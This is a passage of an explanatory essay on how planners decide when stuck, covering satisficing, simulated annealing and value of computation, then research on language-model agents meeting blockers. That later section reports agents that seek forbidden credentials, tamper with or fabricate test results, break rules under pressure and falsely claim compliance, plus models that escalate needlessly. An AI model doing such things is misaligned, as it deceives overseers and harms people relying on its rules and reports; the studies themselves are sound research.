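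The method assumes that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor would treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray in a certain way, the same treatment should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. More exactly, copying what the mentor did elsewhere adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. At each step, the agent works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
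2. The agent looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.

The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how much risk each one adds, so together they limit the total risk. Suppose one number describes each situation, L is 1, and the agent will take a million steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the 2025 analysis gives a limit of about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of about 3.2%. For 100 million steps, the agent uses a stricter definition of "close enough". The limits become 100 mistakes and 0.0001 per mistake, so the total falls to 1%.

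Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent takes T steps, both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow roughly as:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help therefore both fall towards zero, but very slowly when situations are complicated. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent asks, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

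| Numbers describing each situation | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

The agent also needs a good mentor. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a disaster, the agent may too. The mentor's behaviour must also follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and the agent must know which kinds of pattern are possible. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this condition, an agent that asks its mentor on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. In their proof, the possible situations fall into many small sections, and an answer about one gives no information about the others. The agent can't ask about most sections, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

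The agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. No current method does this perfectly, and according to the 2025 paper, its algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The paper also leaves open how an agent could learn cautiously without a mentor. A person who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards, but the agent in this model learns only from the mentor's answers.

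## Bounded rationality and rules that accept a worse step

An agent with no mentor has to decide for itself, often without the time or knowledge to work out the best action. The economist Herbert Simon began the study of such decision-makers, which is called bounded rationality. He argued that people facing hard choices satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one.

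### Searching for something good enough

A satisficer sets an aspiration level, the result it treats as good enough. It then examines its options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. This can greatly shorten the search. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 sequences. A player who looks only for a clearly won position may have to examine fewer than 100 of them.

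If no option reaches the level, the satisficer has nothing to choose. Simon suggests that the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so that some option eventually reaches it. Many used-car dealers set prices this way. They start in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if a car hasn't sold after 24 days.

A stuck planner can also look for more options. In an informal experiment, Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice led to either a very large profit or ruin, with a probability they couldn't calculate. They were reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent alternatives that depended less on luck. Their reaction was sensible, because a new option may be better than all the old ones, whereas lowering the level only changes which of the old ones pass. But inventing options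 takes time, and a planner that invents enough of them will probably overrate one.

### When to lower the level

Simon's main example is a person selling a house. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000. She can't go back to an offer she has refused, and she must sell by a fixed date. Simon shows that her lowest acceptable price each day should equal the average price she would get by refusing and carrying on.

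| Days left after today | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|
| 4 | $274,200 |
| 3 | $269,500 |
| 2 | $262,500 |
| 1 | $250,000 |
| 0 | Any |

The seller should lower her price every day, even though she learns nothing new about buyers, because waiting for later offers becomes a worse fallback as the days run out.

Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, describe a case in which the level should stay the same. A shopper is looking for a television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, each store visit costs her 15, and she can return to any store she has visited. She should buy as soon as she finds a price of 789 or less, however many stores she has tried. At 789, as with Weitzman's boxes, another visit would on average save her exactly what it costs.

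If she keeps to this rule and has plenty of stores to try, she spends 789 on average, including the cost of the visits. If she gets impatient and accepts anything below 900, she spends about 820. Rosenfeld and Kraus asked computer science students to write programs for this task and a harder one. Both tasks had an optimal solution, but the great majority of the more than one hundred programs used rules of thumb.

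The shopper should change her limit if the prices show she was wrong about the market. If ten stores all charge around 1,200, the average is probably well above 1,000, and she should be willing to pay more. But even if she was right, she has a 21% chance of finding no price below 789 in ten stores, so the failures alone are weak evidence.

A planner that lowers its level after every failure, whatever the reason, will eventually accept any plan. Suppose the rover's slow route is closed, and its planner first looks for a plan worth at least 20 points on average. If it lowers the level by 5 points after each failed search, it will accept the slope when the level reaches −10, even though stopping is worth 0. So the level should never fall below the value of the fallback. It must also be a level of average value rather than chance of success, because lowering the rover's certainty threshold made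 the planner accept the slope before the slow route.

### Adjusting several goals

Simon's seller cares only about money, but many planners have goals they can't easily compare. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how they could decide, called aspiration adaptation. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, describes a planner that sets a separate level for each goal and ranks the goals by urgency. It then works as follows:

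1. If it can't meet all the levels at once, it lowers one of them, called the retreat variable, a step at a time until it can.
2. It tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If it can't, it tries the next most urgent.
3. When it can't raise any goal, it carries out the plan.

The choice of retreat variable can determine how much risk the planner takes. Suppose a rover's team wants 4 samples and a battery reserve of 30%. Travel uses 45% of the battery and each sample uses 10%, so the team can't meet both targets. If it lowers the sample target, it gets 2 samples and keeps the 30% reserve. If it lowers the reserve target in steps of 10 percentage points, it gets all 4 samples but accepts a reserve of only 10%. A team that wants to stay safe when its plans fail should therefore choose a retreat variable other than safety.

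Selten tested the theory with people who ran a simulated financial institution. They knew they would very probably face at least one crisis, but not how many loans would fail in it. Some set goals, such as the highest rate of failed loans the institution should be able to survive, while others only chose the investments. Those who only chose investments took more and more risk as long as nothing went wrong, while the risk taken by those who set goals stayed steadier.

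Selten's explanation is that neither group had learned anything about crises from the quiet periods, but setting goals made people notice that they hadn't. The participants who stayed solvent followed his theory more closely than those who went bankrupt, although this doesn't show that following it kept them solvent. His method is useful to a planner that can't estimate the probability of a disaster, because the planner can still decide how bad a disaster it must be able to survive.

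### How long to keep thinking

A planner can also respond to being stuck by thinking for longer. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out around 1990 how to decide when more thought is worthwhile. They treated each computation as an action with a cost, such as the delay it causes:

value of a computation = average value of the best action after it − value of the best action now − cost

This is the value of information applied to thinking. If every computation has a negative value, even after counting the computations that could follow it, the planner should stop computing and act.

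*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two actions. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the planner considers the two rates equally likely. Success is worth 1. The planner can simulate the second action, and each simulation either succeeds or fails.

If the first simulation succeeds, the planner's estimate for the uncertain action rises from 0.5 to 0.556. If it fails, the planner can take the other action and still get 0.5. One simulation therefore improves the choice by 0.028 on average, and it is worth running if the planner loses less than that by running it.

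Now suppose each simulation lowers the payoff by 0.005 and the first one succeeds. A second simulation has no value by itself, because a failure would only return the estimate to 0.5, which wouldn't give the planner a reason to switch, though two failures in a row would. A planner that considers only one simulation at a time therefore stops after the first, while the best policy continues until successes and failures differ by two.

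| Policy | Average result after costs |
|---|---|
| Act without simulating | 0.5 |
| Consider one simulation at a time | 0.523 |
| Best policy | 0.532 |

Hay and his co-authors prove that the short-sighted rule never thinks for too long, but it can stop too early.

The best policy runs 3.6 simulations on average but sometimes runs many more, because whenever successes and failures are equal in number, the planner is back where it started and has the same reason to continue. About once in 660 decisions, it spends more than the 0.083 it would have gained from knowing the true success rate at the start, although its average spending always stays below that amount.

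Which action a planner should think about first can depend on its fallback. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one action is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The planner can learn the exact value of either action for 0.2. If its fallback is worth 0, it should investigate the first action first, because the second looks good enough to take without checking. If its fallback is worth 1, it should start with the second.

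Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning to select computations* that choosing computations optimally is intractable, meaning the work grows too fast to be practical. They propose that an agent learn from experience to estimate the value of each computation, using the fact that this value lies between what a short-sighted planner would calculate and what perfect information would be worth. In the example with simulations, those limits are 0.028 and 0.083 before costs.

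### Learning when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained agents to choose between acting at once and stopping to plan. To act at once, an agent used four neural networks trained to imitate a planner on half of the 20 tasks in each environment. The networks were quick but often failed on the other half. The planner searched ahead with a perfect model of the environment. A 10-step plan took 5 units of time to make and 10 to carry out, so it was worth making if the networks would have wasted more than 5 steps.

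The agent based its choice on how unsure the networks were, how far away the goal was and what it had chosen before, using the values from its last four decisions. Labiosa and Hanna compared it with agents that always used the networks or always made plans of one length. The table gives the average total time, including planning, in each environment.

| Environment | Switching agent | Networks only | Best fixed planner | Share of decisions left to the networks |
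|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The switching agent was fastest in all five environments, but only slightly faster than the best fixed planner in two of them. When planning took longer, the agent relied more on the networks, even though their actions were sometimes worse. When the researchers made 10% of moves random, or added a similar amount of noise to continuous movements, the networks' share of decisions rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%, because errors build up over a long plan.

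Box pushing is the only one of these environments where a mistake can be permanent, since a box pushed into the wrong corner can't come out. It was also where the agent depended most on its information. Its average time rose from 24.3 to 73.9 without the measure of uncertainty, and to 110.7 without the record of earlier decisions. But the time improved to 20.9 without the distance to the goal.

Labiosa and Hanna point out that real planners rarely have a perfect model, and that the environments in their experiments didn't change while the agent was planning. The agent also learned by trial and error in simulation, where it could start another box puzzle after ruining one. If a robot learned when to plan this way in the real world, every permanent mistake would have real consequences.

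### Escaping a local optimum

A planner that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Suppose a program looks for a cheap delivery route by trying small changes, such as swapping two stops. Its current route costs 100, and every small change makes it more expensive. A route costing 90 is two changes away, but the first change raises the cost to 105, so a program that never accepts a worse route won't reach it. The current route is a local optimum, a solution that is better than every solution one small change away but may not be the best overall.

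Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal, gets past this by accepting some worse steps. The program picks a change at random. If the change improves the solution or leaves it equally good, the program accepts it. If the change makes the solution worse by Δ, the program accepts it with this probability:

exp(−Δ/T)

The number T, called the temperature, starts high and falls during the search.

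| Step is worse by | T = 10 | T = 2 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | Almost 0 |

If the program picks the change to the route costing 105, it will usually accept it at T = 10 and almost never at T = 0.5. It therefore explores widely at first and later settles into the best area it has found.

A common way to set the starting temperature, T, is to try some random changes, measure how much worse the bad ones are on average, and decide what share of such steps to accept. If the average is 5 and the share is 80%, T should start at −5/ln 0.8, or about 22.4. The program might then multiply T by 0.95 after every hundred steps. T would fall below 0.5 after 75 reductions, or 7,500 steps.

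This schedule often works well, but it doesn't guarantee the best solution. Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 what such a guarantee requires. From each local optimum that isn't the best solution, the program must accept some minimum rise in cost to reach anything better. Let d be the largest of these minimum rises. If T at step k is c / ln(k + 1), the chance that the program is at a best solution approaches 1 only if c is at least d. The program must also be able to get from any solution to any other, and going back must not require passing through higher costs than going there.

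With d = 10, T would take about 485 million steps to fall to 0.5. For a large problem, cooling this slowly can take longer than checking every solution. The programmer usually doesn't know d either.

Threshold accepting replaces simulated annealing's probability with a limit. The program accepts any step that is worse by less than the limit, which falls to zero during the search. With a limit of 6, it always accepts a step that is worse by 5 and never accepts one that is worse by 7, which simulated annealing at T = 10 would accept about half the time. Programmers often set the limits by measuring how much random changes worsen the solution and working down from the larger values to zero. Ingo Althöfer and Klaus-Uwe Koschnick proved in 1991 that suitable schedules exist, but their proof doesn't show how to find one for a given problem.

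The limit applies to each step, not to the total. Twenty steps that each make the solution worse by 5 would all pass a limit of 6, although together they make it worse by 100. This does no harm if the program keeps a copy of the best solution it has found, because it can return that copy at the end.

### Steps that cannot be undone

When a route-planning program accepts a worse route, it loses only a little computing time, because no van has moved and the program can keep a copy of the earlier route. A rover that takes a worse step suffers the full consequences immediately and may be unable to return. An annealing program may take many thousands of worse steps, and if a rover did the same, even small risks of ruin would soon add up.

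Hajek's guarantee requires a way back from every solution, so it also fails in a world with dead ends. For example, no temperature schedule can free a box stuck in a corner.

Simulating a bad action usually takes as much computation as simulating a good one, but trying a bad action in the world does more harm. Hay and colleagues argue that methods designed for real trials therefore simulate actions with low estimates too rarely. A stuck planner should be willing to simulate actions that look terrible, because it might discover that one of them is better than it seemed. Before acting on the best plan from the simulation, it should judge that plan by the usual standards and allow for errors in the simulation.

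Some real steps can be undone easily enough for annealing to make sense. For example, an engineer can try worse settings on a spare copy of a program, or a driver can turn into a side street and back out again. The planner can then compare the time and resources each trial takes, including those needed to undo it, with what it expects to gain.

Simulated annealing accepts bad steps early, when it has time to recover from them, and becomes stricter towards the end. By contrast, a planner that lowers its aspiration level after each failure is most tolerant when it has the least time left. This can be right for the house seller or the man who owes $40, since their fallbacks get worse as time runs out, but the success of simulated annealing is not evidence for it.

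### Justifying the rule

Someone has to choose a rule for each of these methods, such as how fast to lower a level or when to stop thinking. Choosing it well takes time, and so does deciding how much time to spend on the choice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could first decide how to make that decision, and before that, how to choose a method for making it. If she had to justify every choice by a higher-level one, she would never save anything.

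Some theorists have tried to solve the regress by adding levels until more make no difference. Thorstad objects that people with limited time face a different problem. He also reports that one such theory, by Philippe Mongin, has a solution only if the person would choose the same action whatever the facts were, which would mean ignoring her evidence. Each extra level also takes much more thought and soon brings less benefit, so real planners have good reason to stop after one or two.

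Another reply is that a planner doesn't need to justify a rule each time it uses it, because one check of the rule's record can cover thousands of uses. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter on decision theory, gives the example of catching a ball. A fielder can get to where the ball lands without calculating its path, by moving so that the angle between her and the ball stays within a certain range. The chapter points out that expected utility theory specifies which action to choose, not how to calculate it, so following a reliable rule can be a way of maximising expected utility. In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality, an agent similarly judges hypotheses by their record.

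This reply stops the regress for familiar decisions, but a rule with a good record can still produce a bad choice. Thorstad imagines a satisficer who wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, includes breakfast, has at least three stars, and is within five miles of a conference. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. Simon would call her choice rational because it came from a suitable procedure. Thorstad thinks the rule and the booking should be judged separately, since the rule may be sensible even though the booking is a mistake.

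He makes the same point with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their habit of trusting quick answers may be a good one, because checking everything would take too long, but the answer is still wrong. Likewise, if a stuck planner notices that its rule is about to produce a bad result, the rule's good record is no reason to go ahead.

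The record also has to come from similar cases. The neural networks in Labiosa and Hanna's study did well on the tasks they had learned and badly on the others. If a planner rarely gets stuck, most of its record comes from times when it wasn't stuck. To defend the rule "after three failures, try the long shot", the planner would need evidence of what happened when it tried long shots after three failures, and of how often stopping would have been better.

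One solution is a quick test for unfamiliar cases, like the uncertainty measure Labiosa and Hanna's agent used to decide when to plan. The test needs a record too, but a planner can check one test more easily than every decision it makes.

A rule needs a better record when its mistakes do more harm. Suppose a rule is right 95% of the time, and a careful check loses 1 point but catches every mistake. If a mistake loses 10 points, using the rule without checking loses 0.5 points on average, so the planner should trust the rule. If a mistake loses 1,000 points, the average loss is 50, so the planner should check every time. The planner could skip the check only if the rule were right more than 99.9% of the time, and it would have to see about 3,000 uses without a mistake to be reasonably confident of that. Few planners get stuck 3,000 times in similar situations, so a planner facing a possible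 disaster should make the check or choose a step it can undo.

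## What AI agents do when they are stuck

Researchers can make AI agents get stuck thousands of times in similar situations. These agents are language models that work on a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a test that adds twelve kinds of blockers to 102 software repairs. The paper covers 19,371 runs by eight models.

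| Type of blocker | Kinds | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier that needs outside help | 6 | The disk is read-only | Ask for help |
| Barrier to testing | 3 | The agent can't read the tests | Save the repair and say it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The connection fails twice, then works | Try again |
| No bug | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Report this |

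Each run had a generous limit of 80 steps, and 98.5% of runs with no blocker or only a temporary fault ended sooner. The agent could always finish honestly by marking its work as unverified and explaining why.

### When an agent has seen enough

To tell an agent that gives up too early from one that carries on too long, Chen and colleagues had to decide when each agent had enough evidence that it needed help. For every blocker, they listed the required evidence, and the agent never saw the list. A program compared the agent's commands and their results with the list and marked the first step at which the evidence was complete. For example:

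- If the disk is read-only, one error message that identifies the problem is enough.
- If a software package is missing, the agent must see an error that names it and also fail to install or download it.
- If the agent loses its connection to the computer it works on, it must get three connection errors in a row, because the temporary fault produces the same error twice before it clears.

This evidence doesn't prove that the repair is impossible. A real connection might come back on the fourth try, so an agent that keeps trying for a few more steps may be acting sensibly.

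On the barriers that need outside help, 98.6% of runs reached the evidence point, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then ran another 38.9 commands on average, and only about a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps. The agent used up its budget in 33.5% of all runs on these barriers. The table shows how much the models differed.

| Model | Used up budget | Used up budget, with escalation tool | Made an unsafe request | Escalated when it had the tool |
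|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 4.05% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 0.37% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 4.24% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 18.05% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 0.55% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 3.31% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 19.7% |

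Programming skill alone doesn't explain which models used up their budgets. The two GPT-5.6 models repaired the most unblocked tasks and the two Qwen models the fewest, yet all four almost always stopped in time.

Chen and colleagues count a request as unsafe if the agent seeks credentials it shouldn't have or tries to tamper with the tests, even if the system refuses. Every unsafe request they detected on these barriers came after the evidence point, and they argue that persistence drives agents to make such requests. The timing only weakly supports this, because an agent has no reason to look for a way around a barrier until it meets one, and the evidence was usually complete soon after that. The differences between models also don't fit the argument well. Haiku used up its budget in nine runs out of ten and hardly ever made an unsafe request, while Sol never used up its budget and made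 unsafe requests in about 4% of runs.

### Letting the agent hand over the task

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with an escalation tool. An agent that used it filed a report on the blocker and the help it needed, and the run ended. In 4,271 pairs of runs, the agent reached the evidence point both with and without the tool. In these pairs, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents took 7.5 steps on average to collect the evidence in both cases, so the difference lay in what they did after collecting it.

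The tool had little effect on Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely used it, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor, a simple program that detects signs of a blocker and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. On 102 new tasks with added blockers, the model's escalation rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After each accepted escalation, a script standing in for a human helper removed the blocker so the agent could continue. The share of completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, or about one for every two escalations, so asking for help was a much better fallback than giving up.

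Agents sometimes asked for help too soon. In ten runs with the tool, the agent escalated a temporary connection failure without repairing anything, although the fault would have cleared after two failed commands. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Trying again would have taken only one step and shown whether the fault was temporary.

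The tool prevented more than a thousand exhausted budgets and caused ten premature escalations, but ImpasseBench contains far more lasting barriers than an ordinary working day might. The tool prevented about 27 exhausted budgets per hundred runs on lasting barriers, and caused about 1.2 premature escalations per hundred runs with a temporary connection fault. If temporary faults were more than about 22 times as common as lasting barriers, premature escalations would outnumber the exhausted budgets prevented. A premature escalation may also do more harm than an exhausted budget, since it can lose a repair that would have worked.

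The value of escalating also depends on how good the report is. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra judged 74.1% of the reports on lasting barriers good enough for the recipient to act on at once. Nearly all of them identified the blocker, but 35.7% were incomplete about what the agent had already done or checked. The judge rated its own reports highest, although it didn't know which model had written each one.

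### Deciding when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied the choice to ask for help in a simpler setting, where they could calculate the right answer. Eight models predicted facts such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. Escalating has a fixed cost and a correct prediction costs nothing, so the general threshold for a single attempt becomes:

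threshold = 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

The researchers first tested the models without telling them how bad an error would be compared with an escalation. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows how many times worse an error would have to be than an escalation for that threshold to be right.

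| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

By the researchers' estimate, a model with a threshold over 100% would usually escalate even if its prediction were certain to be right. The other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, because the models weren't given the costs. But an organisation that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would get a much more cautious agent, perhaps without realising it. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious.

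The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate from its behaviour. If a model escalated as often without accuracy information as it did when the stated accuracy was 85%, they took its own estimate to be 85%. On this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. Mixtral 8x7B's average estimate was 97% and Llama 3.3 70B's was 76%, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates ranged from 38 points too low for some loan decisions to 27 points too high for some online comments.

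Overconfidence has the same effect as setting the threshold too low. If the correct threshold is 75%, a model that overestimates its accuracy by 20 points will act when its real chance of being right is only 55%. If an escalation counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4, acting at 55% gives an average loss of 1.8.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried telling two models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and giving them more time to reason. The table shows how often each model made the right choice given that ratio.

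| What the researchers added | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Scores from the runs without cost information are hard to interpret, since the models couldn't know which ratio they had to meet. In the runs with cost information, more reasoning raised Qwen's score by about 15 points and GPT-5-mini's by about 11. Qwen hardly used the cost information without the extra reasoning.

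Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected loss from acting and compared it with the loss from escalating. The fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which weren't in its training.

But the model had learned to use an accuracy figure, not to estimate one. When the researchers left out the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates its ability to estimate, because the choice is sometimes easy. If an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate unless it is at least 98% sure, and a rough guess is enough to show that it isn't. When an error was 4 times as bad, the model's score without the figure was only 48–68%. A stuck agent is in the same position,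 because nobody tells it how likely its next attempt is to work.

### Impossible tasks and pressure to finish

In ImpasseBench, an agent that breaks a rule usually gains nothing. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a required signature. An agent that kept the rule had to stop slightly short of the goal, and it had no way to ask for help. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

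These instructions raised the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated the same rule. Models varied widely. With the instructions and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. In half of the runs where the agent broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before the first reminder, so in those runs telling it at the start to finish was enough. Reminders that didn't tell the agent to continue made almost no difference.

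In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used the work tools. Lee and colleagues also had a language model examine 178 runs in which the agent broke a rule only under pressure. In 60 of them, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied. An employer therefore can't rely on an agent's own report to find out whether it broke a rule.

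In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they couldn't legitimately get, so the tests could pass only if the agent cheated. The agent could always stop and explain the problem, but without further help, both models tested cheated every time. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in cheating after each addition of help.

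| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that names this form of cheating | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that names it, and tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction to stop and report | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction, tool and automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

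Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only addition. A direct instruction stopped most of Qwen's cheating, but the other 13 runs continued to the 60-step limit. When the tool and the automatic stop were added to the instruction, 15 of the 16 runs ended with a report that the setup had failed. On a similar task that was possible, the agents succeeded in every run and never escalated, so none of the additions made them give up too soon there.

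These samples are small and come from two impossible tasks, and a reporting tool may have a larger effect in other settings. Matter cites Gomez's study of eight models, in which an escalation option alone reduced cheating from 23.6% to 15.0%, and adding a policy reduced it to 5.3%.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, got very different results with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents worked on seven repairs whose tests no correct repair could pass. They changed the tests in 3 of the 52 runs where a message falsely said they had permission, and in none of the other 150, even when they learned that another agent had done so without punishment.

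Matter's agents had to discover that the task was impossible, and at first no rule specifically mentioned the form of cheating available to them. Zhang told the agents at the start that they couldn't pass the tests by repairing the code, told them not to change the tests, and let them stop or escalate. The two studies also used different models. Any of these differences could explain why one group always cheated and the other almost never did. Zhang also had only two to seven runs for each combination of model and conditions, which is too few to rule out a low rate of violations.

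Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested five older models on tasks such as planning an urgent trip under a rule against flying. When no permitted route arrived in time, the agent could meet the deadline only by breaking the rule. All five models followed a smaller share of their rules under high pressure. GPT-4o's share fell from 71% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 69% to 47%. Keeping signs of urgency from the part of the agent that made the plans reduced Gemini's fall from 22 points to about 13.

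### Whether the agents are gambling

An agent takes a calculated gamble if it weighs its chance of success, the possible gain and loss, and its fallback, and would choose differently if these factors changed enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results partly fit this description, since the models generally escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher, and some used the stated costs.

An agent that uses up its budget could be choosing sensibly from its own point of view. Suppose a finished repair is worth 100 points, stopping is worth 0 and further steps lose no points. The threshold for carrying on is then zero, so the agent should keep trying as long as it has any chance of success. Somebody pays for the computing, and other people may suffer if the agent breaks a rule, but an agent with limited liability can leave both out of its calculation.

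Some of the behaviour is harder to explain this way. When the connection failed for good, 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's commands after the evidence point repeated ones it had already run since then. Suppose a fault is initially equally likely to be temporary or permanent, and a temporary fault has a 50% chance of clearing at each try. After ten failures, the chance that the fault is temporary is about 0.1%. Yet even with the escalation tool, Kimi ran another 45 commands on average in this situation. That would be a good gamble only if it assigned almost no value to handing over the task.

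The office tasks provide better evidence that the agents were not calculating carefully. Without the added pressure, agents broke rules from documents about seven times as often as rules from the user, even though breaking either kind did the same harm. An agent that weighed only the harm and the gain would have broken both equally often. It might reasonably have guessed that the user cared more about a rule she had mentioned, but the documents were just as clear about who had the authority to approve the action.

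Jiang and Tang claim that capable agents deliberately trade safety for success, but the agents' success rates give this claim little support. If breaking rules helped agents succeed, their success rates might be expected to rise under pressure, but they rose for only two of the five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall in compliance, and its success rate fell from 66% to 59%. This doesn't disprove the claim, because its success rate might have fallen further if it had kept the rules. Jiang and Tang also had GPT-4o rate how far each agent's written reasoning made excuses for breaking rules, but such excuses don't show that the agent weighed the pros and cons before acting.

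Agents can therefore use odds and costs they are given, at least if they have time to reason. None of these studies shows a stuck agent working out the odds for itself and then deciding that a long shot is worth taking.

### Why they carry on

Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. This is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of the same model with and without such training, so the large differences between models could come from other parts of their design. Lee and colleagues show that instructions to finish cause more violations, but acknowledge that they didn't test models trained to persist. Matter found a similar effect in a program called Repo2Run. With a direct instruction and an escalation tool in place, the agent still cheated in 13 of 16 runs. It cheated in none after Matter removed a reminder about the tests that appeared after each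 step and switched to a prompt that put less emphasis on passing them. These experiments show that pressure in a prompt can increase violations, but measuring how much of an agent's persistence comes from training would require comparing training methods.

Agents may also carry on because they overestimate their chances. Chen and colleagues know what evidence each agent had seen, but not what chance of success it inferred. Their monitor more than doubled Qwen's escalations without changing the available tools, which suggests that the model had not combined the evidence it had. But the monitor also offered a partly completed report, so Qwen may have escalated because the offer hinted that it should or made it easier. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking agents to estimate their chance of success at several points and comparing the estimates with the outcomes. Poor estimates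 are unlikely to explain the agents' behavior in the office tasks, where they could usually meet the goal by breaking the rule.

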